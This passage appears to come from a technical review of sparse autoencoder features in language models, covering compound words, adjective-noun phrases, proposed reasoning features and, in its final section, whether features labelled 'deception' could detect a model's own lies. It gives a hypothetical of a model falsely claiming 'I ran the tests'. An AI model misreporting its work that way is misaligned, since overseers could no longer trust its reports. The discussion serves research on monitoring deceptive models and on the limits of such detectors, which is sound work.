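Nagar and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut", and the results hardly changed. They concluded that this behaviour comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. It may also come partly from spelling, because "bookstore" shares the strings "book" and "store" with its parts, whatever the compound means. An invented compound has no established meaning that could move its vector away from the sum. The averages also mix "bookstore", which is a store, with "hamstring", which isn't a string in the ordinary sense, so they are weak evidence about compounds whose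 meaning the parts don't predict.

### Three ways to represent "yellow shovel"

If the activation for a phrase were the sum of the activations for its words, an ideal SAE would give the phrase the features of each word. "Yellow shovel" would activate every feature that "shovel" does, plus the features for yellow. Anyone who interprets a model's state by listing its active features more or less assumes this.

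An SAE might instead have a feature for the pair of words that replaces one or more of the features for the single words. Or adding the adjective might replace many of the features active on "shovel" with others that have no obvious connection to yellow. In that case, a list of features that describes "shovel" well would describe "yellow shovel" poorly.

### When the penalty favours pairs

The sparsity penalty can favor using a single feature for a frequent word combination, as the "central bank" example showed. How strongly it does so depends on how often the parts also occur alone.

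Suppose a model stores colour along one axis and objects along another. Yellow and red point in opposite directions, and so do shovel and bucket. Each property that is present has a strength between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An SAE could have four features for the single properties, four for the pairs (yellow shovel, yellow bucket, red shovel and red bucket), or all eight.

For colour strength a and object strength b, the single features cost λ(a + b). The pair features cost λ√2 times the larger of a and b. For instance, if the yellow is stronger than the shovel, the SAE has to use its "yellow shovel" feature and a little of "yellow bucket", so that the shovel and bucket parts partly cancel. These are the average penalties, in units of λ:

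| Dictionary | Colour and object together | One property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four single features | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Four pair features | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| All eight | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If there is room for only four features, features for pairs of properties give a lower loss than features for single properties when more than about 78 percent of inputs contain both properties. If there is room for eight, having both kinds gives the lowest loss. A real SAE has too few features to cover every combination, so it should have pair features only for frequent ones, such as "central bank", and not for rare ones, such as "yellow shovel".

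*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested data of this kind, in which every input combined one property from each of two sets. When the two properties in an input always had equal strength, five SAEs learned mostly features for pairs, and only one of the five learned any property separately. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. A few training settings produced features for separate properties, but other SAEs trained with the same settings learned pairs and reached a lower loss.

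Readers objected that the SAEs had not failed. When the strengths are equal, all the data lie on the two diagonals, so they argued that the pairs describe the data better and that the "true" features exist only in the minds of the people who made it. One of the post's writers accepted this for the first dataset. The objection is weaker for language, where "yellow" and "shovel" each often appear without the other.

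### The union test

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the features of a combination are the union of the features of its parts. They began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. In the main version, activations had 50 dimensions and up to 100 true features, each present in a fifth of the inputs, independently of the others. They trained ReLU SAEs on these data, then recorded which SAE features were active for one true feature, for another, and for both together.

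SAEs with enough features passed the test. The overlap between the combined set and the union of the separate sets was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The result held with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 true features, although SAEs with far too few features failed badly. In this data, unlike the colour and shape data, no pair occurs more often than chance, so the SAE gains little by learning pairs. The test shows that SAEs can combine features as a union under favourable conditions.

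They then turned to real models. They put together 200 chains of phrases, each with one noun and up to five adjectives, mostly for colour, size or condition. A chain might start with "This is a shovel", continue with "This is a yellow shovel" and go on adding adjectives. At each step, they recorded the active features at the noun's tokens only. If S₀ is the set for the bare noun and Sₖ the set after k adjectives, the share of lost features is

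R = |S₀ \ Sₖ| / |S₀|

The numerator is the number of features in S₀ that are missing from Sₖ. If "shovel" activates 100 features and 40 of them are inactive in "yellow shovel", R is 40 percent. If the phrase activated the union of the two words' features, all 100 would stay active.

R was typically between 20 and 60 percent. Bolik and colleagues tested five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found much the same pattern in all of them. Losses were smallest in early layers, where activations depend most on the word itself. They grew with depth and levelled off at about 50 percent for a single adjective. Phrases with five adjectives lost roughly another 20 percentage points, most of it when the second was added. Between consecutive phrases in the chain, the largest change usually came with the first adjective.

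A loss of 50 percent caps the Jaccard similarity between the two sets at 0.5, even if the adjective adds no new features. One harmless adjective therefore seems to change the features at a noun about as much as rewording changed those at the end of Karne's Serbian sentences, though the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

Pair features can't account for losses this large. The Gemma SAEs in the main experiments have on average 60 to 150 active features per token, so a loss of half is a loss of dozens of features. A feature for "yellow shovel", if one existed, would replace only a few of them. The results fit a wider change in the set of active features much better, but R counts only the features that disappear, so it doesn't show whether features for yellow appeared at the noun.

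In "This is a shovel", the noun directly follows an article. A feature for nouns in that position should turn off when any adjective comes between them, but its loss wouldn't mean the model had lost information about the shovel. The large effect of the first adjective is consistent with grammar playing a part. Inserting a filler, as in "This is a, well, shovel", would give a baseline for how many features disappear when the change has nothing to do with the object.

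### Why TopK SAEs can't pass

A TopK SAE must fail the union test because it allows only k active features per token, and "shovel" alone already uses all k. Any feature that the adjective adds therefore replaces one of these. With k = 64, eight new features for "yellow" would displace 12.5 percent of the features for "shovel", even if the model's own representation of the shovel stayed the same.

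The SAEs for GPT-2 small had a fixed budget, so part of their loss is an artefact of that budget. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which has no fixed budget, and they lost a similar share. The budget therefore can't be the main explanation across models, although training for sparsity pushes any SAE somewhat towards small sets.

### Which features disappear

A feature can drop out of the set because its value has fallen slightly below the threshold or because the activation now points away from it. Bolik and colleagues examined the values before the SAE applied its threshold, starting with lost features that had already been active in an earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 percent of these had a value near zero at the noun, a range that extended up to the threshold and so included features that only just missed it. Few were strongly negative. Mistral was the clear exception,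 with almost all such features strongly negative.

Bolik and colleagues tested whether a lost feature had been active earlier by applying the SAE from the layer where it disappeared to the activations of all lower layers. In the Gemma models and GPT-2 small, 50 to 80 percent of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer. In the Gemma models, this was usually at the noun itself. The figure for Llama was about 40 percent throughout. The model may thus have already used the information and no longer represent it, in which case an SAE applied only to the later layer would miss it. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because an SAE trained on one layer may give inaccurate results on another.

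Bolik and colleagues considered two familiar explanations. One is interference, since feature directions aren't at right angles and adding "yellow" slightly changes the values of features with nearby directions. To estimate this effect, they added random combinations of feature directions to the activation for the bare noun. This caused losses of a similar size in some layers of the Gemma models, mainly the early and middle ones, whereas the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. The added vector was also as long as the original activation, so it probably disturbed the activation much more than a single adjective would.

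The other explanation is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. Bolik and colleagues argue against it because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost about as many features as other types. But all their Matryoshka SAEs were trained on Gemma 3, and all the others on different models. The comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE type from that of the model, so absorption may contribute more than they suggest. Training both types on the same layer of one model would separate the two effects.

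There is little evidence about what the lost features represent. Bolik and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label up to 100 lost features per layer and an equal number that survived the first adjective, then scored the labels on new texts. Lost features scored slightly lower, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Bolik and colleagues suggest that lost features may depend more on context or be harder to put into words. It's unclear from the scores whether "yellow" turns off features for tools and digging or features for bare nouns, which matters to anyone who uses a list of active features as a description.

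### Categories and typical members

The same study tested whether the overlap between feature sets matches people's sense of which things belong together. It used data from psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items are of a category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. If features stand for properties such as flying and singing, "robin" should share more of them with "bird" than "penguin" does.

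Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and ranked the members of each category by the Jaccard similarity between their SAE features and those of the category name. For most categories, this ranking barely correlated with the human ranking. Cosine similarity between the original activations did no better, so the mismatch may come from the model rather than the SAE. The test also depends on how a model represents the word "bird", which can differ from how it represents facts about birds.

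Both methods did better at sorting items into categories. The score for this is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the human categories. The table shows the best layer for the activations, and the best layer and SAE for the features:

| Model | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
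| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The features did slightly better than the activations in the three larger Gemma models, but each Gemma model had six SAEs to choose from, which favours the features. The features did clearly worse in GPT-2 and Llama. Overall, turning activations into sets of features brought them no closer to human categories.

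### Adjectives that change the noun

Human language arguably wouldn't pass the union test either. A fake gun isn't a gun, so a good representation of "fake gun" should perhaps lose some of the features of "gun".

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, studied such cases with three sets of questions. The first tests whether a sentence remains true without its adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but someone who arrested an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. The second tests what follows when a broader noun replaces the original. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. The third includes compounds such as "turncoat", which looks as if it names a type of coat, as "trenchcoat" does, but doesn't.

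The 12 models tested, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, gave erratic answers. When asked whether the adjective can be dropped, Gemma 2 2B scored 78 before instruction training and 30 after it. On the elephant questions, five models scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the correct answers were yes. These are older, small models, and current ones may well do much better.

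Dhar and colleagues had more success with probes. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of every fifth layer to predict the answers to the first two sets of questions. The classifiers did better than chance in all the models, and usually did best in the middle layers. The activations therefore contain some information about how an adjective affects a noun, even in models that don't use it reliably. The study didn't examine SAE features, so it is unclear whether any of them represent this information.

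The reply is correct about "fake" and "alleged", but it doesn't explain the losses that Bolik and colleagues found. Their adjectives mostly describe an object without making it something else. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, and nearly everything true of elephants, apart from their size, is true of a small elephant. Adding such adjectives gives no reason to expect half the features to disappear.

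It is also unclear whether "fake gun" should lose its gun features. A feature labelled "guns" could mean that the text is about guns, in which case it should stay active for a fake gun, or that the object is a gun, in which case it should not. The label rarely shows which meaning is correct. Researchers could learn more by sorting adjectives by type and comparing how many of the noun's features each type removes. If features follow meaning, "fake" and "alleged" should remove more than "yellow" does. If all adjectives remove about the same number, grammar or the position of the noun is a more likely cause.

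### Adding two features by hand

A researcher can also combine features directly, without a phrase. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a feature from its direction alone. They fine-tuned the models' later layers to write a label when the feature's direction is added to the activations for a short prompt. On features that weren't in the training data, the best version's labels agreed with existing labels in 52 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the test set.

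Meng and colleagues then added two directions at once, each at half strength. These are the examples they give in the main text:

| Label for one feature | Label for the other | Label for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and fatigue | Deadlines and timeframes | Deadlines and exhaustion |
| River names and descriptions | Overflowing | River overflow |
| Love and enthusiasm | Coffee and its contexts | Love of coffee |

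The model can thus recover both meanings from a sum, which fits the idea that features combine by addition. But these are selected examples, without a success rate. The researchers also made the combinations themselves, whereas Bolik and colleagues measured what happens when a model reads a phrase. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to interpret a sum of features even if it doesn't represent real phrases that way.

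Adding two directions also loses their order. "Love of coffee" describes a relation between love and coffee, but the sum doesn't specify that relation, so the fine-tuned model must have filled in the most likely one. "Houseboat" and "boathouse" would be a better test, since they differ only in which noun is the main one, and the sum of a "house" feature and a "boat" feature would be the same for both.

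### No direct test on idioms or compounds

No published study appears to have tested SAE features on a standard collection of idioms or compounds, so there is no systematic evidence on whether SAEs have features for idiomatic meanings. Matthews and colleagues found a feature that responds to the set phrase "question indigène", but the phrase's meaning is largely literal.

Google has published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Gomes traced the eight idioms, and these could be used to test whether a feature tracks an idiom's meaning or its string. A feature for the idiomatic meaning of "a piece of cake" should be inactive at "cake" in the first layers and become active around layers 3 to 5. It should also be active on "easy" but not on "a slice of cake" or a sentence about an actual dessert. A feature that responds to the idiom from the first layer onwards is more likely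 to track the string.

The collection that Nagar and colleagues used includes human ratings of how much each part of a compound keeps its meaning. Researchers could check whether "bookstore" shares more features with "store" than "hamstring" does with "string". If the overlap is the same whether or not the part keeps its meaning, the shared features probably track spelling.

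## Features proposed as signs of reasoning

Researchers also use SAE features to look for behaviours, such as planning a solution or abandoning a failed approach. A behaviour is harder to test for than a word sense because it usually extends over many tokens and has no dictionary entry. A model that switches methods often writes "Wait", but it can switch without writing that word. The word also occurs in text that involves no reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance", an example from Wang and colleagues. If researchers looked only at texts in which models solve problems, a feature for the token "wait" would look like a feature for reconsidering.

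Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of proposed reasoning features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and found none that met their criteria. This is strong evidence against the usual way of finding reasoning features, but much weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders have no such features.

### Selecting features by contrast

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing each feature's activity on chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, with its activity on other text. They call the features with the largest differences reasoning features. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary and style, so a large difference doesn't show whether the feature tracks reasoning, vocabulary or style.

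Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active on paraphrases that preserve the reasoning. Comparing a feature's activity on a collection of reasoning text and a collection of other text tests only the first requirement.

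They took reasoning text from two collections, one of 1,000 difficult mathematics problems and one of about 6,000 questions on many subjects, and compared it with text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and articles. They sampled 1,000 pieces of up to 64 tokens from each collection and recorded each feature's highest activity in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. The average d of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so the features do separate the two kinds of text.

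The researchers repeated this in 22 configurations, varying the model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method. The six models had 2 to 12 billion parameters and included a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

The features selected using the mathematics problems were largely different from those selected using the general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly for both, so the small overlap suggests that topic and style influenced the selection. The two collections may also involve different kinds of reasoning.

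Because the texts are short, the selection also favours features that respond to short stretches of text. A piece of 64 tokens is about 50 words long, which is enough for "First, I need to" but seldom enough for a model to try an approach, find a problem and start again.

### Token injection

Ma and colleagues then tested whether particular tokens could activate each candidate feature outside reasoning. For each candidate, they found the tokens and strings of two or three tokens on which it was most active on average. They inserted some of these into texts from the Pile in eight ways, such as putting three tokens at the beginning, scattering them through the text or replacing random words with them. For each method, they compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without. The same procedure could also test features labelled "deception".

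They called an effect strong if d was at least 0.8, medium from 0.5 and weak from 0.2, and required each effect to be statistically significant. A feature's category depended on its strongest response to any of the eight methods. These are some of the results, as numbers of features out of 100:

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Strong | Medium | Weak | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
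| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In the 14 configurations of the main experiments, 45 to 90 percent of candidate features responded to injected tokens. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43 to 96 percent.

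These percentages include weak effects. If a feature's values follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 means that the average text with insertions activates the feature more strongly than 58 percent of texts without them, where 50 percent means no effect. For a d of 0.8, the figure is 79 percent. Strong effects occurred for 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates in the main experiments, but for only 1 to 8 percent in the two Gemma 2 models.

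Ma and colleagues conclude that superficial word patterns drive most candidate reasoning features. If we count only medium and strong effects, this holds in 10 of the 14 main configurations and in none of the four with Gemma 2. Tokens clearly influence many of the other features, but a weak effect doesn't show that tokens explain most of a feature's activity.

Taking the strongest of eight responses could inflate the counts by chance, though probably not by much. With 500 texts in each group, chance typically moves d by about 0.06. If the insertions had no effect on a feature, the strongest of its eight responses would reach a d of 0.2 in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

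A bigger problem is that the texts with insertions were compared only with unaltered texts. They should also have been compared with texts that had three random tokens inserted. Putting tokens at the beginning was the most effective method for about 70 percent of features in the one configuration for which the researchers report this, and some features may respond to the strange opening it creates.

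The averages can also make the effect look larger than it is for a typical feature, because a few very active features dominate them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, average activity was 417 on unaltered texts, 550 after injection and 558 on mathematical reasoning, so injection seems to account for almost the whole difference between unaltered texts and reasoning. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so injection accounts for only about a third of the difference in medians.

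A feature that responds strongly to particular words may still track meaning, since words carry meaning. A feature for the concept of finance would presumably respond to "mortgage", "lender" and "loan" even in a text about gardening. To show that a feature depends on particular words, researchers also need to test it on text that conveys the same meaning without those words.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

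The next stage did this for candidates with a negligible response to injection. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration, or 248 in the main experiments. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's favourite tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it. Gemini proposed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round:

- texts without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern, which counted as false positives if the feature reached more than half its highest activity on the reasoning texts
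- paraphrases of reasoning texts, which counted as false negatives if activity stayed below 5 percent of that maximum

The process stopped after three valid counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified each feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features from the additional models and ranking methods.

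The published examples come from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and some clearly show features responding to particular words or phrases. One feature responded to the "I" in "First, I need to". It was strongly active in text about needing to unlock a front door or wipe a table, but inactive on a paraphrase that divided 9 cookies among 3 friends without the phrase. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china.

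These features had passed the injection test, although they depend on wording. "First, I need to" is longer than the one to three tokens the researchers usually inserted, which may be why the test missed it. Token injection underestimates how much features that respond to longer phrases like this depend on surface form.

### Would any detector pass?

Some of the counterexamples are less clear. In one supposed false positive, someone works out whether a car's tyres need air by checking the recommended pressure and finding the tyre that looks low. In another, a prisoner plans an escape through a ventilation shaft. Both involve planning, so a genuine reasoning feature might well be active on them.

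Some paraphrases, by contrast, lose most of the original reasoning. One original text is a plan for answering a question about what counts as context for an AI system. Other paraphrases in the same collection turn plans like this into plain statements, for example that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users want. A reasoning feature should not respond to these statements. Ma and colleagues don't report having people check whether the false positives lacked reasoning and the paraphrases preserved it.

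The stopping rule is also strict. Ten rounds allow for 50 texts of each kind, and three errors of each kind are enough to stop. A fairly good detector, with a 10 percent chance of error on each text independently, would fail about 79 percent of the time.

Of the 153 candidate features, 31 percent reached the stopping point in the first round and 75 percent within two. A detector with a 10 percent error rate would reach it within two rounds only about once in 200 attempts. The strict rule therefore does not fully explain the candidates' failures, although unclear counterexamples may account for some of them.

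A positive control would help to settle this. It would apply the same procedure to a detector already known to recognise reasoning, such as a probe trained on many styles of reasoning or a separate language model that scores each text. If that detector also failed, the test would be too strict or its counterexamples faulty. Ma and colleagues report no such control, so a result of zero out of 248 doesn't show how good a detector would have to be to pass. The clear cases don't need a control, because a feature that responds to "First, I need to" in a sentence about wiping a table is plainly not a reasoning feature.

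The conclusion also applies only to single features selected by contrast. A group of features might identify reasoning together, as groups of eight identified word senses in He and colleagues' experiment. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue word and some aspect of reasoning.

### Influencing a behaviour without detecting it

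Researchers sometimes use steering as evidence that a feature represents reasoning. Steering means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the model then reasons more, the feature may represent reasoning, or it may only represent a word such as "wait". Steering with a "wait" feature would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then reconsider its answer because a reconsideration usually follows that word.

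Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate reasoning features, one at a time. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, accuracy stayed at 27 percent with one feature and fell to 20 and 10 percent with the others. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 38 percent to between 14 and 33 percent. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but 14 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general, so the results are weak evidence about what the features represent.

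In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, in DeepSeek's Llama model. They averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked and subtracted the overall average, which gave them a single direction rather than an SAE feature.

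Adding this direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. The direction taken from the original Llama model, before its reasoning training, caused backtracking in the DeepSeek model but not in the Llama model, even though it didn't directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" as next tokens. The activations therefore seem to contain something that contributes to backtracking before any cue word appears.

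The direction was nevertheless a poor detector of backtracking. Ward and colleagues found it in much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and it was absent from some places where the model did. They suggest it is one of several signals the model combines.

### Why sparsity may favour a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might represent a cue word better than the reasoning around it. It differs from token frequency, which gives common strings an advantage for another reason. They write the activation during reasoning as

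h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text. The random vector g represents everything that varies between texts, such as the wording and how a problem is divided into steps. It spreads evenly over n directions at right angles to v₁ and to one another. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the squared length of g, or its energy, averages 1.

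Suppose the SAE already has one feature for each of these directions. Under an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best feature values for a given activation are its coordinates, each reduced in size by λ/2, or set to zero if smaller than that. If a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue's value falls from 1 to 0.9, however large n is.

The varied part fares much worse because it spreads the same total energy over many small coordinates. The theorem limits the share of its energy that the SAE recovers, on average, to

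2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / 2b

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, any coordinate smaller than 0.1 disappears:

| Directions (n) | Typical coordinate | u | Upper bound on recovered share | Exact average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The last column comes from an exact formula in the proof. With 900 directions, the SAE keeps only coordinates at least three times the typical size and loses almost everything except the cue. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

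The size of the effect depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.02 and 400 directions, the SAE would recover about 72 percent of the varied part's energy instead of about 1 percent. The theorem also assumes directions fixed in advance, whereas real SAEs learn them. Ma and colleagues present the model to motivate their experiments, not as a full account of training.

The more important assumption is that the varied part has no constant component. If every reasoning text also shared a direction for "working through a problem", whatever the words, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours stable components over varying ones. It favours tokens over reasoning only if tokens are the stable part, which the experiments have to establish.

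### Rewarding features that persist

A topic usually lasts for many tokens, while a spelling or a part of speech changes from one token to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes one remedy that uses this difference. The method reserves 20 percent of the features for high-level content and, as in a Matryoshka SAE, trains them to reconstruct each activation as well as they can by themselves. The other features reconstruct what is left.

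An extra term in the training objective makes the high-level features similar on neighbouring tokens. If zₜ is the list of their values at token t, one half of the term is the average of

−log[exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₜ, zⱼ))]

where s is the cosine and the sum covers the previous token from the same text and tokens from other texts in the batch. The other half makes the same comparison in the opposite direction. The term is small when a token's features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of unrelated tokens. The comparison with other texts matters because features that never changed would otherwise be a perfect solution.

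Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B and a small Pythia model. They trained probes on the features to identify an exam question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. For Gemma, all three types had an average label score of 0.83, so the usual scoring of labels didn't reflect the difference.

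However, the subject of an exam question is a topic, and persistence is a doubtful criterion for other kinds of meaning. In "she sat on the river bank and called her bank", the sense of "bank" changes within a sentence, and backtracking may be just as brief. A feature that has to stay similar from one token to the next is better suited to representing a topic, such as biology, than a word sense or backtracking. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features also stayed active after the subject had changed, perhaps because the model retained the earlier context.

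### Encoding passages instead of tokens

Other researchers use SAEs to encode whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses sentence-level steps of a chain of thought because one token can have different roles in different contexts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, report that probes on step-level features can predict whether a step is correct and logical.

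Wang and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary text. Their chunk-level SAEs divide a document into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average activation of each chunk:

μ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₗ) / l

where l is the number of tokens. In a chunk of 128 tokens, something that affects a single activation contributes only 1/128 of its strength to the average, while something present throughout contributes all of it. A single "wait" therefore matters much less than it does to a token-level SAE, unless the model carries information about it forward to later tokens.

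There are three versions. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, which the model has processed separately, so details of the wording help only if they recur there. Joint-Chunk does both. All three have 65,536 features, and the researchers trained them on the same billion tokens as a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B.

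Predicting the neighbour seems to make the features less dependent on shared words. One test used the features to find, among 749 candidates, a chunk from the same document as a given chunk but with few words in common. The right chunk ranked in the top five 77 percent of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64 percent with the Temporal SAE.

### Counting high-level features

Wang and colleagues found that 34.8 percent of the features sampled from a chunk-level SAE (Mean-Chunk) were high-level, compared with 17.2 percent for an ordinary SAE (BatchTopK). They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each feature, without telling it which SAE the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if one concept fitted at least six of the texts and no rule about wording or format was enough to explain them. The difference between the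 two SAEs is far too large to be due to the random choice of features.

Unused features in the BatchTopK SAE can't explain the gap. Every sampled feature stayed in the denominator, so a feature that was never active would have counted as a failure. But fewer than 0.025 percent of the features in any of the SAEs had been inactive over the preceding 10 million tokens, which is less than one feature in a sample of 1,000.

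Rarely active features might still explain part of the gap, because they may not have ten good examples in the test documents. The BatchTopK SAE concentrated its activity on far fewer features than Cross-Chunk did. But rarely active features could explain the whole gap only if about half of the BatchTopK features lacked usable examples while all the Mean-Chunk features had them. Wang and colleagues don't report how many features had too few examples.

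This count includes topics, styles and functions as concepts, so the doubling doesn't mean there are twice as many features for reasoning or word senses. Averaging over a passage probably favours topics. Nearly two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features also failed.

The Temporal SAE scored 16.8 percent, slightly below BatchTopK. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only a fifth of the Temporal SAE's features, the high-level ones, have to persist. If all the high-level features in a random sample passed and no others did, the score would be only about 20 percent. Counting the high-level features separately would be a better test.

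### Backtracking without cue words

Wang and colleagues also tested five kinds of reasoning: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each, a DeepSeek model wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words. The researchers used 400 of them to choose the feature that best distinguished that kind of reasoning from the others and from ordinary text. Before the test, they fixed this feature and a threshold that at most 5 percent of ordinary documents exceeded.

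For each of the remaining 100 passages, the DeepSeek model wrote one new passage that kept the reasoning but removed the usual cue words, and another that kept cue words but removed the reasoning. This makes it possible to distinguish a response to reasoning from a response to cue words, which a comparison of reasoning and web text does not.

The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66 percent of the passages that backtrack without cue words, while the BatchTopK and Temporal features each detected under 5 percent. The threshold allowed false detections on up to 5 percent of ordinary documents, so the two token-level features did no better on these passages than they might on ordinary documents.

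The test is harder for the token-level SAEs by design. The rewriting removed the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features from the passages with reasoning, and added such words to the passages without it. It did not do the same for any wording the Mean-Chunk feature might depend on. Wang and colleagues reasonably defend this as a realistic test of detecting reasoning that lacks obvious cues, but it doesn't treat the SAEs equally. Ma and colleagues' counterexample procedure would be a natural way to look for the Mean-Chunk feature's weaknesses.

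Backtracking is also only one of the five kinds of reasoning. The overall score averages the share of reasoning without cue words that a feature detects and the share of passages with cue words but no reasoning that it correctly rejects. A feature that never responded would score 50 percent, because it would miss all the reasoning but reject every passage that had only cue words. BatchTopK scored 46.6 percent. The Temporal SAE scored 25.9 percent, so its features responded to at least 48 percent of the passages with cue words but no reasoning. Three Joint-Chunk SAEs with different settings scored between 59 and 64 percent, which is better than never responding but well short of reliable detection.

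The advantage might come partly from how the researchers combined activity over a document. A token-level feature can exceed its threshold at any of hundreds of tokens, while a chunk-level feature has only a few chances. When they averaged the BatchTopK feature's values over chunks of 128 tokens after training and reset the threshold, it rejected 24 percentage points more of the backtracking passages that had only cue words, but detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages.

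Chunk-level features can indicate that a passage contains backtracking, but not at which token or sentence the backtracking begins. Researchers who want to know what the model represented just before it backtracked would still need features, probes or directions that work at individual tokens.

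## Features labelled deception

A feature that became active whenever a model lied would let developers catch lies that the text doesn't reveal. SAEs for large models have features with labels such as "deception and betrayal". In 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described such features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

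### Four readings of the label

A feature labelled "deception" could track the word, the topic, a lie that a character tells in a story, or the model's own attempt to mislead the person it is answering. These readings predict different responses:

| Text | The word | The topic | A character's lie | The model's own lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception Island has a natural harbour" | active | silent | silent | silent |
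| "The firm hid its losses from investors" | silent | active | silent | silent |
| In a story, a burglar tells a guard, "I work here" | silent | possibly active | active | silent |
| A model tells a user, "I ran the tests", but it ran none | silent | silent | silent | active |

A feature could serve as a lie detector only if it tracks the model's own lies. Researchers can't directly observe a model's intentions, so they usually define its lies by behaviour, for example as answers that contradict those it gives when it has no reason to lie.

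### From the label to the lie

The case against trusting the label has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A label describes the texts on which a feature is most active.
2. Most texts that would suggest the label "deception" discuss deception. They report a fraud, accuse someone of lying or narrate a betrayal.
3. A text that deceives seldom discusses deception. "I checked the figures twice" is a lie if nobody checked them, but nothing in the words shows it.
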